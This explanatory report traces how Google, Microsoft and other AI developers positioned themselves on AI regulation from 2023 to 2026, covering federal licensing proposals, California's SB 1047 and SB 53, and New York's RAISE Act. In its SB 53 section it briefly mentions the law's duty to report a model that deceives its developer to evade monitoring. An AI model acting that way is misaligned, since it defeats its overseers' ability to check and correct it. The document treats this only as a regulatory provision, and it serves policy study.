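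The data centre licence could also have helped Azure. Every developer of a powerful model would have had to rent from a licensed host or become one, and Microsoft was well placed to qualify early. Smith anticipated some of this suspicion, writing that a host need not be as large as Microsoft, that a power company or a model developer could build its own data centre and qualify, and that developers should have several vendors to choose from. How much the licence would have helped Azure depends on how many smaller hosts could have met the standard, which Smith left to be worked out later.

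### Google's "hub and spoke"

In its policy paper, Google asked existing regulators, such as those for banking or medicine, to update their oversight to cover AI, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Walker (2023), president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, introduced the paper on 19 May in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*. Google also wanted regulators to report regularly on gaps in the law, which Fortune suggested might eventually lead to a new agency. It asked for a legal safe harbour so that leading developers could work together on safety research without breaching antitrust law.

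Google was more explicit in June. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, had asked the public how to hold AI systems to account, with questions about audits and licensing. More than 1,440 people and organisations replied, according to NTIA. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) reports that Google filed its comment on 12 June, the last day for replies.

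The filing, as quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, supported "a hub-and-spoke approach" rather than a "Department of AI". The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January. The spokes would be the existing regulators, each overseeing AI in its own industry with NIST's advice. Google argued that a new agency would write "upstream" rules on the technology itself, which could not adapt to the many settings where people use it. Walker similarly told The Washington Post that regulators need to understand the nuances of each sector, according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*.

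The two companies hardly disagreed about how to regulate applications. Smith had approvingly quoted Google's white paper on this point, and both wanted to build on NIST's framework. They disagreed about who, if anyone, should examine the underlying model. If a bank and a hospital both used the same frontier model, Google's plan would have the banking regulator check whether the bank lends fairly and the medical regulator check whether the hospital's diagnostic tool works. Neither regulator would have much reason to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody would have to do so before release. Smith's plan would give the new agency that job.

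Google's plan has a reasonable defence, since most harm from a general-purpose technology depends on how people use it, and a single agency would struggle to know enough about lending, medicine and every other field. The defence is weakest for dangers that belong to no sector. Google later repeated the idea in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, comparing an AI agency to a "Department of Engines". In response, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* that NIST can't be the hub because it isn't a regulator and doesn't want to become one, and that twenty agencies examining the same model would each lack the expertise to judge it.

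Walker's argument about expertise may well have been sincere, but Google also had an antitrust reason not to ask for licences. The trial over its search monopoly opened on 12 September 2023.

The companies' positions in the filings also did not follow their business models. Microsoft and Google, both diversified companies, were at opposite ends of the range, and Microsoft's position was close to that of OpenAI, a model-only developer in which it had invested. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* reports that Microsoft repeated its call for licences for both models and infrastructure, and that OpenAI suggested future models with significant risks might need registration and licensing. Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs with regulators beforehand and supported mandatory adversarial testing before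 release. Google accepted that audits and assessments could help but warned that they were hard to do well.

### Voluntary promises in July

Although they disagreed about agencies, both companies signed the same promises. On 4 May the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Microsoft responded in Smith's paper with pledges to apply NIST's framework to all its AI services, have experts independent of the product team try to break high-risk systems before release, and publish an annual report on how it managed AI.

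On 21 July the White House announced commitments from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for safety risks before release and to share information about dangers with governments and one another. They also promised to invest in protection against security threats, including from insiders, and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They agreed to develop ways to mark AI-made images and sound, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do.

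The companies gave up little by making these promises, which applied only to models more capable than those already on the market, excluding GPT-4 and its rivals, and set no penalty for breaking them. Breaking a public promise was somewhat risky because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but no official was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these ones. Google later described its progress as significant in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, and outsiders had little to compare that account with.

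Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. They said it would support safety research, identify good practice and share what it learned with governments. In October the Forum announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on testing models. Google had wanted competitors to be able to compare safety methods without antitrust trouble. The Forum gave them a place to do so, but it offered no legal safe harbour and could not stop a member from releasing a model.

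The voluntary commitments suited Google's public position because they needed neither a new agency nor a new law. Microsoft treated them as a first step. Smith told the Senate in September that the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to self-regulation alone.

### Smith's testimony in September

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that would create an independent oversight body and make companies register and obtain licences for high-risk AI. In his written testimony of 12 September, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step".

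He endorsed most of its main parts, including the licences, the independent body, testing before deployment, safety brakes and customer checks. He again asked for licences for cloud providers. He also thought Congress should replace Section 230 with something better suited to AI. Section 230 is the American law that largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Google had defended that protection before the Supreme Court earlier in the year, in a case about YouTube's recommendations.

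Smith's reservations were about how the rules would work. He told the senators that a "large variety of hugely important details" remained, and singled out the effect of licences on open source models, which others can download and change. He wanted cloud hosts to be required to check their customers "at least" in high-risk or sensitive cases, and wanted lawmakers to weigh the checks against privacy and free expression. He did not repeat his May suggestion that cloud hosts report heavy computing use to a regulator. He also asked for agreements under which a system judged safe in one country would count as safe in another, as happens with aircraft. Microsoft would benefit greatly from such agreements because it sells the same software almost everywhere.

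Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies responsible. Smith spoke of accountability throughout his testimony but never addressed private lawsuits. That omission may matter more than any of the points above, because lawsuits expose a company to costs that no agency controls. Supporting a framework also committed Microsoft to less than supporting a bill would have, since senators had not yet fixed the penalties or the threshold. Still, Smith had now backed licences in a paper, in a federal filing and before a Senate subcommittee, and each time he included licences for Microsoft's own line of business.

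### The charge that licences would shut out rivals

Many critics thought Microsoft and OpenAI were asking for protection from competitors. By September the argument that regulation would favor big technology companies was popular, according to Fortune's *Big tech warns regulation stifles AI innovation* (2023). Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made it in a talk on regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to control its regulator. He called the talk "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, which he credited for the valley's success. Others warned that heavy rules would push AI development abroad.

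Delay would probably hurt a small company more than paperwork would. For example, a start-up spending a hypothetical $10 million a month on staff and rented chips would spend $30 million during a three-month wait for a licence, before making its first sale. Microsoft would wait just as long, but it would keep selling Azure and Office, and it already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI.

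After the hearing, GeekWire suggested to Smith that only a certain number of companies would have the lawyers and money to get through a licensing process. Smith agreed that the point was critical. He said that a regime open to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards", and that the regime shouldn't slow innovation either. He added that a lot of thought should go into who needed a licence, for what uses, and how onerous the process should be.

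In his reply he stated aims but proposed no way to achieve them, such as a time limit for the regulator's decision, lower fees for small companies or public money for their testing. The Blueprint contains a partial answer, because a high threshold would exempt almost every start-up. But it would help least in the case that most worried critics, that of a young company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would need a licence just as it first became a serious competitor.

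Open models raise a harder problem, because once a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer then can't know which cloud the model runs on or who the customers are, so Smith's rules, applied strictly, would have stopped companies from publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. Microsoft had a commercial interest in open models by September, because Meta had named it the preferred partner for the July release of Llama 2, a family of models with downloadable weights. Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4 and might not have needed a licence, but a successor could have needed one.

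Some critics had concerns other than protecting start-ups. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that licensing would delay or deny the public the benefits of AI, regardless of who developed it. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had led Google's Ethical AI team, worried that lawmakers would defer too much to industry when they wrote the rules, according to CSET. Their criticism applies to Google's plan as much as to Microsoft's, and perhaps more to voluntary commitments.

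Smith told GeekWire that he expected an executive order that autumn and some movement on legislation in 2024. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, and it directed the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained large models. It created no licences, and Congress passed no licensing law in 2024.

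## 2024: Google and Microsoft on California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have turned many of the safety promises developers had made at the White House into legal duties and added duties for cloud providers. Google's registered position was to oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it. Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers, but its position is much harder to establish. OpenAI opposed the bill outright, and Anthropic cautiously accepted it after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

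### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations. The companies were therefore arguing about duties on models they had not yet released.

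The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

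Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a copy without trade secrets or security-sensitive passages and give the attorney general the full version on request.

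A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. For Google, a shutdown could have included the copies running in its search engine and those it sold to businesses. Under the bill, the developer decided when a shutdown was necessary and had to consider whether switching the model off could disrupt critical infrastructure.

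Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, keep records that let others repeat its tests, and add safeguards. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have made that judgment itself, and the attorney general could have challenged it later in court. "You don't have to get permission from the government," Wiener told a hearing in June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

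In such a lawsuit, the court would have judged whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of other companies developing similar models. A company with weaker tests than its competitors would have had a harder time defending itself, so the legal standard would have risen as the industry's practices improved.

From 2026 each developer would also have needed an independent audit every year. The auditor would mostly have checked the developer's internal controls and the steps it took to comply with the bill. But the bill also required reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to consider the quality of the tests to some extent. A chief technology officer or more senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

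Under the bill's whistleblower protections, an employee or contractor could have told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small for the bill's other rules to cover. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

### How the bill changed

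Legislators rewrote the bill several times, so an objection that was accurate in March could be wrong by August. They had amended it three times by 16 April. The largest changes came in June, when the bill was in the Assembly's privacy committee, and in mid-August, shortly before the final votes.

| Provision | Spring | After the June committee changes | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
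| Exemption for models judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Optional | From 2028, with a certificate needed before release | Every year from 2026, with no certificate |
| State body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves regulations |
| Annual filing by developers | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
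| What cloud hosts had to ask about large customers | Whether they intended to deploy a covered model | Whether they intended to train one | Whether they intended to train one |
| Public price lists for cloud computing and model access | Yes | Yes | No |

The exemption in the first row drew much of the early criticism. In a letter of 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called it a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it but would have had to vouch for its safety before training. CalChamber concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models. That overstated the effect of the version the privacy committee examined in June, which only subjected a model without the exemption to the other duties. But the committee agreed that developers couldn't sensibly assess a model that didn't exist yet, and removed the exemption.

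Wiener made his last big concessions on 15 August. He removed the perjury clause, dropped the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard for developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The June version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final text required reasonable care, the negligence standard.

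The August version was weaker in some respects, but it brought audits forward by two years and kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's regulations on which models the law covered. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill, saying the changes would appease "a couple of leading AI companies" and do little for academics and open source developers.

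The amendments also removed two proposals that could have affected Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. One was the public price lists, which Wiener had defended in June as a way to help start-ups buy computing power. The other was CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant as an alternative to the few large cloud providers. The final bill called only for a plan for such a cluster, and only if the legislature funded it.

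### Google's letters

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging tech policy, wrote to members of the Assembly and Newsom's administration in June. She argued that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks and harms, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

The privacy committee's analysis for its 18 June hearing listed no position for Google. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's later analysis listed Google as opposing the bill unless amended, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The same analysis listed Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Google's position suggests that it would have accepted some version of the bill, but press accounts of its letters describe general complaints, not the amendments it wanted.

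Google's most quoted complaint, reported in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, was that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Bensinger (2024), in *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, attributes a similar remark to Meta. The Markup's attribution to Google is probably right, because the article quotes the wording directly and quotes a different sentence from Meta's letter.

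The bill's definition of a developer weakens the claim that companies would leave California. It depended on what a company trained and at what cost, not on where it had its offices. Moving engineers to Texas would not have released Google from the bill if it still offered Gemini to Californians. To avoid the duties, Google would have had to keep its best models out of the state where it has its headquarters and many of its customers. Wiener compared the threat to warnings that companies would leave California over its 2018 privacy law, and said they had not left.

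Friend's argument about known risks is more substantial, and it fits Google's 2023 opposition to rules on the underlying technology. SB 1047 was such a rule. It aimed to prevent disasters that no AI model had yet caused, and it would have done nothing about a biased hiring tool or an AI-generated scam. But Wiener had supported other bills on some of those problems, so omitting them was a fair criticism of SB 1047 only if the legislature could pass just one AI law.

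Google's objections on record are ones any developer could have made, though its letters may have included more specific ones. OpenAI argued at least as strongly as Google that innovation would leave California, although it had no cloud business to protect.

Google did not publicly drop its opposition after the August amendments. Maginative, a trade publication, described them as an effort to ease the concerns of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but on 27 August Bensinger still listed Google among the companies with concerns. Google and Microsoft said little in their letters about the whistleblower protections, according to The Markup, and Google declined to comment on the protections.

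### What the trade associations said

The most detailed objections came from trade associations. CalChamber signed its March letter on behalf of a coalition that included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). In May SIIA (2024) and other groups told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Two groups from outside the AI industry, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, also registered opposition.

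In March CalChamber objected that the bill gave duties to anyone who "operates" a computing cluster. The word could apply to several companies, including the owner of the machines and the owner of the software that runs them. This problem would matter most to Google and Microsoft as cloud hosts, and the final text still did not define the word. CalChamber also objected that hosts would have to collect personal data, guess what customers intended to do, and install a kill switch.

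CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators before the August vote, warned that such checks would drive customers to cloud providers outside the United States. This is a plausible risk for customers with secrets to protect, since the attorney general could have demanded the host's records about those customers. But the alert misquoted the bill, complaining that hosts must predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the privacy committee had changed that word to "train" in June. The difference matters because far more customers deploy large models than train them.

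The final text had also partly addressed the privacy objection by letting a host ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. CalChamber (2024) repeated the outdated quotation in its 6 September letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, and called the customer checks "industry-killing".

CalChamber's other main complaint was that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. It gave the example of someone who trains a copy further on data about biological weapons that the original developer never used. It compared this to holding an engine maker responsible for an unsafe car that someone else designed.

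The June committee analysis supports part of this complaint. Under the version of the bill it examined, the original developer remained responsible for an adapted model until the extra training reached nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The committee noted that much less training could change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had said its models began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of modifications.

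By August, though, CalChamber was exaggerating. It told Newsom that developers would be liable for any potential harm from a modified model, but the bill required reasonable care against unreasonable risks and excluded harms that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. It also warned that the bill covered "automated phishing campaigns", which was true only of campaigns that did damage on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or a $500 million loss.

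Trade associations also disagreed about who would benefit. Chamber of Progress (2024), an industry group, said in March that the bill would limit competition and in June that it would entrench the largest developers. If that were right, Google would have had a reason to support the bill. In August, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill was meant to prevent theoretical and its costs "all too real". Chamber of Progress signed that letter, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The signatories also regretted that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.

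This table groups the main objections by the business that gave a company reason to raise them.

| Objection | Who raised it publicly | Business affected |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should regulate frontier models | OpenAI, trade associations | Developing models |
| The bill would push AI work out of California | Google, OpenAI, trade associations | Developing models |
| The bill would not address known risks | Google | Developing models |
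| The state could act before any harm occurred | Anthropic | Developing models |
| Developers would be responsible for other people's modifications | Meta, trade associations | Developing models, especially open ones |
| Cloud customers would leave to avoid the checks | Trade associations | Hosting |
| Companies that build on large models would lose access to the best ones | Trade associations | Selling to business customers |

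Google and Microsoft had more reason than OpenAI to raise the last two objections, but only trade associations are on record as doing so. A cloud provider may well have suggested them, though it could have been Amazon, which also belongs to some of these groups, and CalChamber's letters don't identify the source of each point.

Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were each lobbying against the bill or belonged to a group that was. It warned that members don't necessarily support all of a group's positions. Anthropic, for example, told Newsom within weeks that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

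### Microsoft's position

Microsoft sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, according to The Markup, which reports of its contents only that they included little about whistleblowers. The privacy committee's June analysis listed no registered position for Microsoft, and Transformer mentions none in its account of the later Judiciary Committee analysis. Nobody spoke for Microsoft or Google on the bill at the June hearing, where representatives of TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and other groups registered their opposition.

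BSA, a software industry group that includes Microsoft, told the hearing that it opposed the bill unless it was amended. This position was milder than TechNet's, but it can't be taken as Microsoft's own.

Microsoft's 2023 proposals are an even better reason not to assume that it agreed with the trade associations, since Smith had asked for licences for cloud hosts on top of customer checks like those in SB 1047. Having proposed know-your-customer checks to the Senate, Microsoft could not easily have called them industry-killing. It could still have opposed the bill consistently, for example because it wanted one federal system or thought the liability clauses were too broad. Without a public position from the company, there is no way to tell whether it made either argument.

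Open source developers criticised the bill at a town hall Wiener held at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but they were speaking for themselves. OpenAI's opposition isn't evidence of Microsoft's view either, even though Microsoft was its largest investor.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a supporter of the bill who had left OpenAI that year, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The bill's text makes this doubtful. The model was almost certainly too small to be covered, so an employee would have had to show reasonable cause to believe it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. His example better supports his general point that companies under commercial pressure may not follow their own procedures.

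### OpenAI and Anthropic

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. He thought states should deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also thought SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

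Kwon did not object to the audits, the penalties or the duties on cloud hosts. This fits the prediction that a model-only developer would care less about duties on hosts, but it is weak evidence because he gave almost no detailed objections to anything in the bill. He also praised three bills in Congress. By his description, one would give legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would provide research resources, the third would support education, and none would require OpenAI to test a model.

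OpenAI already favored federal rules in 2023, when it asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency. The practical question was what should happen if Congress did nothing. SB 1047 would have applied except where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. OpenAI and CalChamber also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as evidence that the federal government was acting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

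On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks asking for specific changes to the bill. He proposed that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and give up enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill, according to The Markup.

Anthropic got part of what it asked for. Wiener dropped the division but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, according to The Nation (2024). The largest fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. Some supporters of the bill had expected Anthropic to welcome stricter oversight and were disappointed, The Nation reports.

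Bensinger reports that Anthropic said in August its concerns about innovation were "greatly reduced" and the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it still found some provisions troubling or ambiguous. Ghaffary (2024) also describes Anthropic as more supportive after the amendments, and notes that OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two model-only developers, were on opposite sides, as Google and Microsoft had been on licensing in 2023. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, a company it partly owned. Anthropic's reputation for safety may partly explain why it and OpenAI differed, but Anthropic had also negotiated changes that made the bill easier for it to accept.

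### Replies from supporters and Google staff

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their main reply to the developers was that the companies had already promised much of what the bill required. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action told the June hearing that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises in Seoul a month earlier. Microsoft had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

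Kagan argued that voluntary promises put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, because careful testing takes time and careless competitors can release first. Wiener added that new executives under pressure to make a profit might abandon their predecessors' promises. These replies are strong on testing and protocols, since the companies could hardly call those requirements impossible after promising something similar. They don't address the objections to liability for modified models or to duties on cloud hosts, neither of which the Seoul commitments included.

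Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought that liability was the companies' real concern. He told The Markup that the technology industry was not used to the standards that makers of most other products have to meet. A fear of liability could explain why Google would sign a voluntary promise but oppose a similar legal duty. However, Google could also have worried about how a court would interpret vague terms such as "unreasonable risk".

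Some of Google's staff supported stronger rules. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for better protection for people who raise warnings about AI. The privacy committee quoted their letter at the start of its analysis and recommended expanding the bill's whistleblower provisions. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including people from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They wrote as individuals and were a tiny share of these companies' employees, but their letter shows that some people in the industry considered the bill's duties reasonable.

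Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

### The veto and Microsoft's November statement

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, so opposition had grown despite the amendments. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had come out against the bill between the two Senate votes.

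Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how models were used, so it would have applied strict rules to large models even for simple tasks while exempting small models that made important decisions with sensitive data.

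Both reasons resemble arguments the industry had made. CalChamber had complained since March that the bill confused a model's size with its risk, and since 2023 Google had wanted regulators to focus on uses of AI. But Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Congress. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might need its own rules if Congress did not act, as long as those rules were based on evidence. He did not criticise the customer checks or the other duties on cloud hosts.

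His first reason, that small models can also be dangerous, supports extending the rules to them or adding a second law more clearly than it supports having no rules for large ones. His second reason has the same gap as Google's 2023 plan, since some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, aren't tied to a particular use.

On 1 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Smith issued a joint statement on AI start-up policy with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had campaigned against SB 1047 through the website stopsb1047.com. The four men wanted governments to regulate AI only where the benefits outweighed the costs, and to aim their rules at people who misuse it. They also defended open source models and argued that developers should be free to train models on data much as people learn from books.

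The statement put much more weight than Smith's 2023 paper on the burden of rules on small companies, but it did not withdraw his call for licences. Licensing only a few of the most capable models could still pass a cost-benefit test. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to side with start-ups, which rent computing power from Azure.

The statement contained no proposals on the customer checks that Microsoft recommended in 2023. It also came a month after the veto, so it is poor evidence of what Microsoft asked for in its letter on SB 1047.

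## 2025 to May 2026: state laws, preemption and the EU code

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Google and Microsoft said almost nothing about it in public. They said more in Washington, where Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models and Smith warned senators against the kind of approval he had recommended in 2023.

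### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's full duties, including a published safety framework, apply only to developers above both the 10^26 threshold and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, so Google would have these duties even if Gemini earned nothing. A start-up with an equally capable model and few sales would have only the lighter duties.

The law requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then, and to follow its own explanation, but it sets no standard that a model has to meet. A company that adds safeguards as soon as a model gives an untrained person useful help with a pathogen complies, and so does one that waits until the model can plan a whole attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, called this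 "a very light-touch approach".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it aimed to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
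| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Identify and question large customers | None |

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Under the July version of the bill, any theft of a model's weights would have counted, according to an earlier Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis. Under the final text, a theft or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might have nothing to report unless someone was hurt. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

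In July the committee had also added yearly outside audits, to start in 2030 so that a market for auditors could develop. It compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Legislators removed the audits in September to answer opponents' concerns. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they used internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

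Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 put no duties on cloud hosts, so Google and Microsoft had much less reason to fight it. Microsoft may also have had few duties under SB 53 as a developer, because the law defines frontier developers as companies that train frontier models, and OpenAI trains the models behind most of Copilot. Whether the law covers Microsoft depends on how much computing power it uses to train its own models.

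### Positions on SB 53

The committee's list of registered positions from 11 September doesn't include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Meta. The only large developer listed is Anthropic, as a supporter.

Trade associations were more outspoken. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless amended, while Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. So did a "Business Software Association", which is probably BSA, whose members include Microsoft. If so, BSA took a harder line on SB 53 than it had on the much stricter SB 1047. But the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

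CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote a joint letter, which the committee quotes at length. Google belongs to CCIA, and both Google and Microsoft belong to TechNet. The three groups thanked Wiener for his amendments and then objected that:

- the revenue test ignored small companies with dangerous models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek;
- the bill did not clearly excuse a developer when an unrelated company substantially modified its model;
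- the reports to the state could expose trade secrets or help attackers;
- a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

The first objection has some independent support, because Newsom's experts had also advised against thresholds based on developer size. They said such thresholds might miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. But the objection also suited the associations' largest members. A rule that covers every frontier model gives smaller competitors the same paperwork as Google, and in their letter the associations also asked, section by section, for lighter duties on everyone already covered. Opponents were apparently not united on this point, since the committee says legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100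 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

The letter's second objection repeats one from 2024 and matters to any company that sells access to models for others to adapt. The letter raised no objections about hosting, since the bill no longer had duties for cloud hosts.

Anthropic told Wiener that it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted safety practices similar to its own, but feared that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes. Its position is close to what one would expect of a company that presents itself as careful, since SB 53 would hold competitors to roughly what Anthropic already did.

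By the same reasoning, SB 53 should have burdened Google and Microsoft very little, since Google had published a safety framework in 2024 and Microsoft followed in February 2025. They may have stayed silent because little was at stake, or because they left the argument to their associations. OpenAI took a middle course, writing to Newsom in August to ask that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

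### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, whistleblower protection covered contractors, and penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

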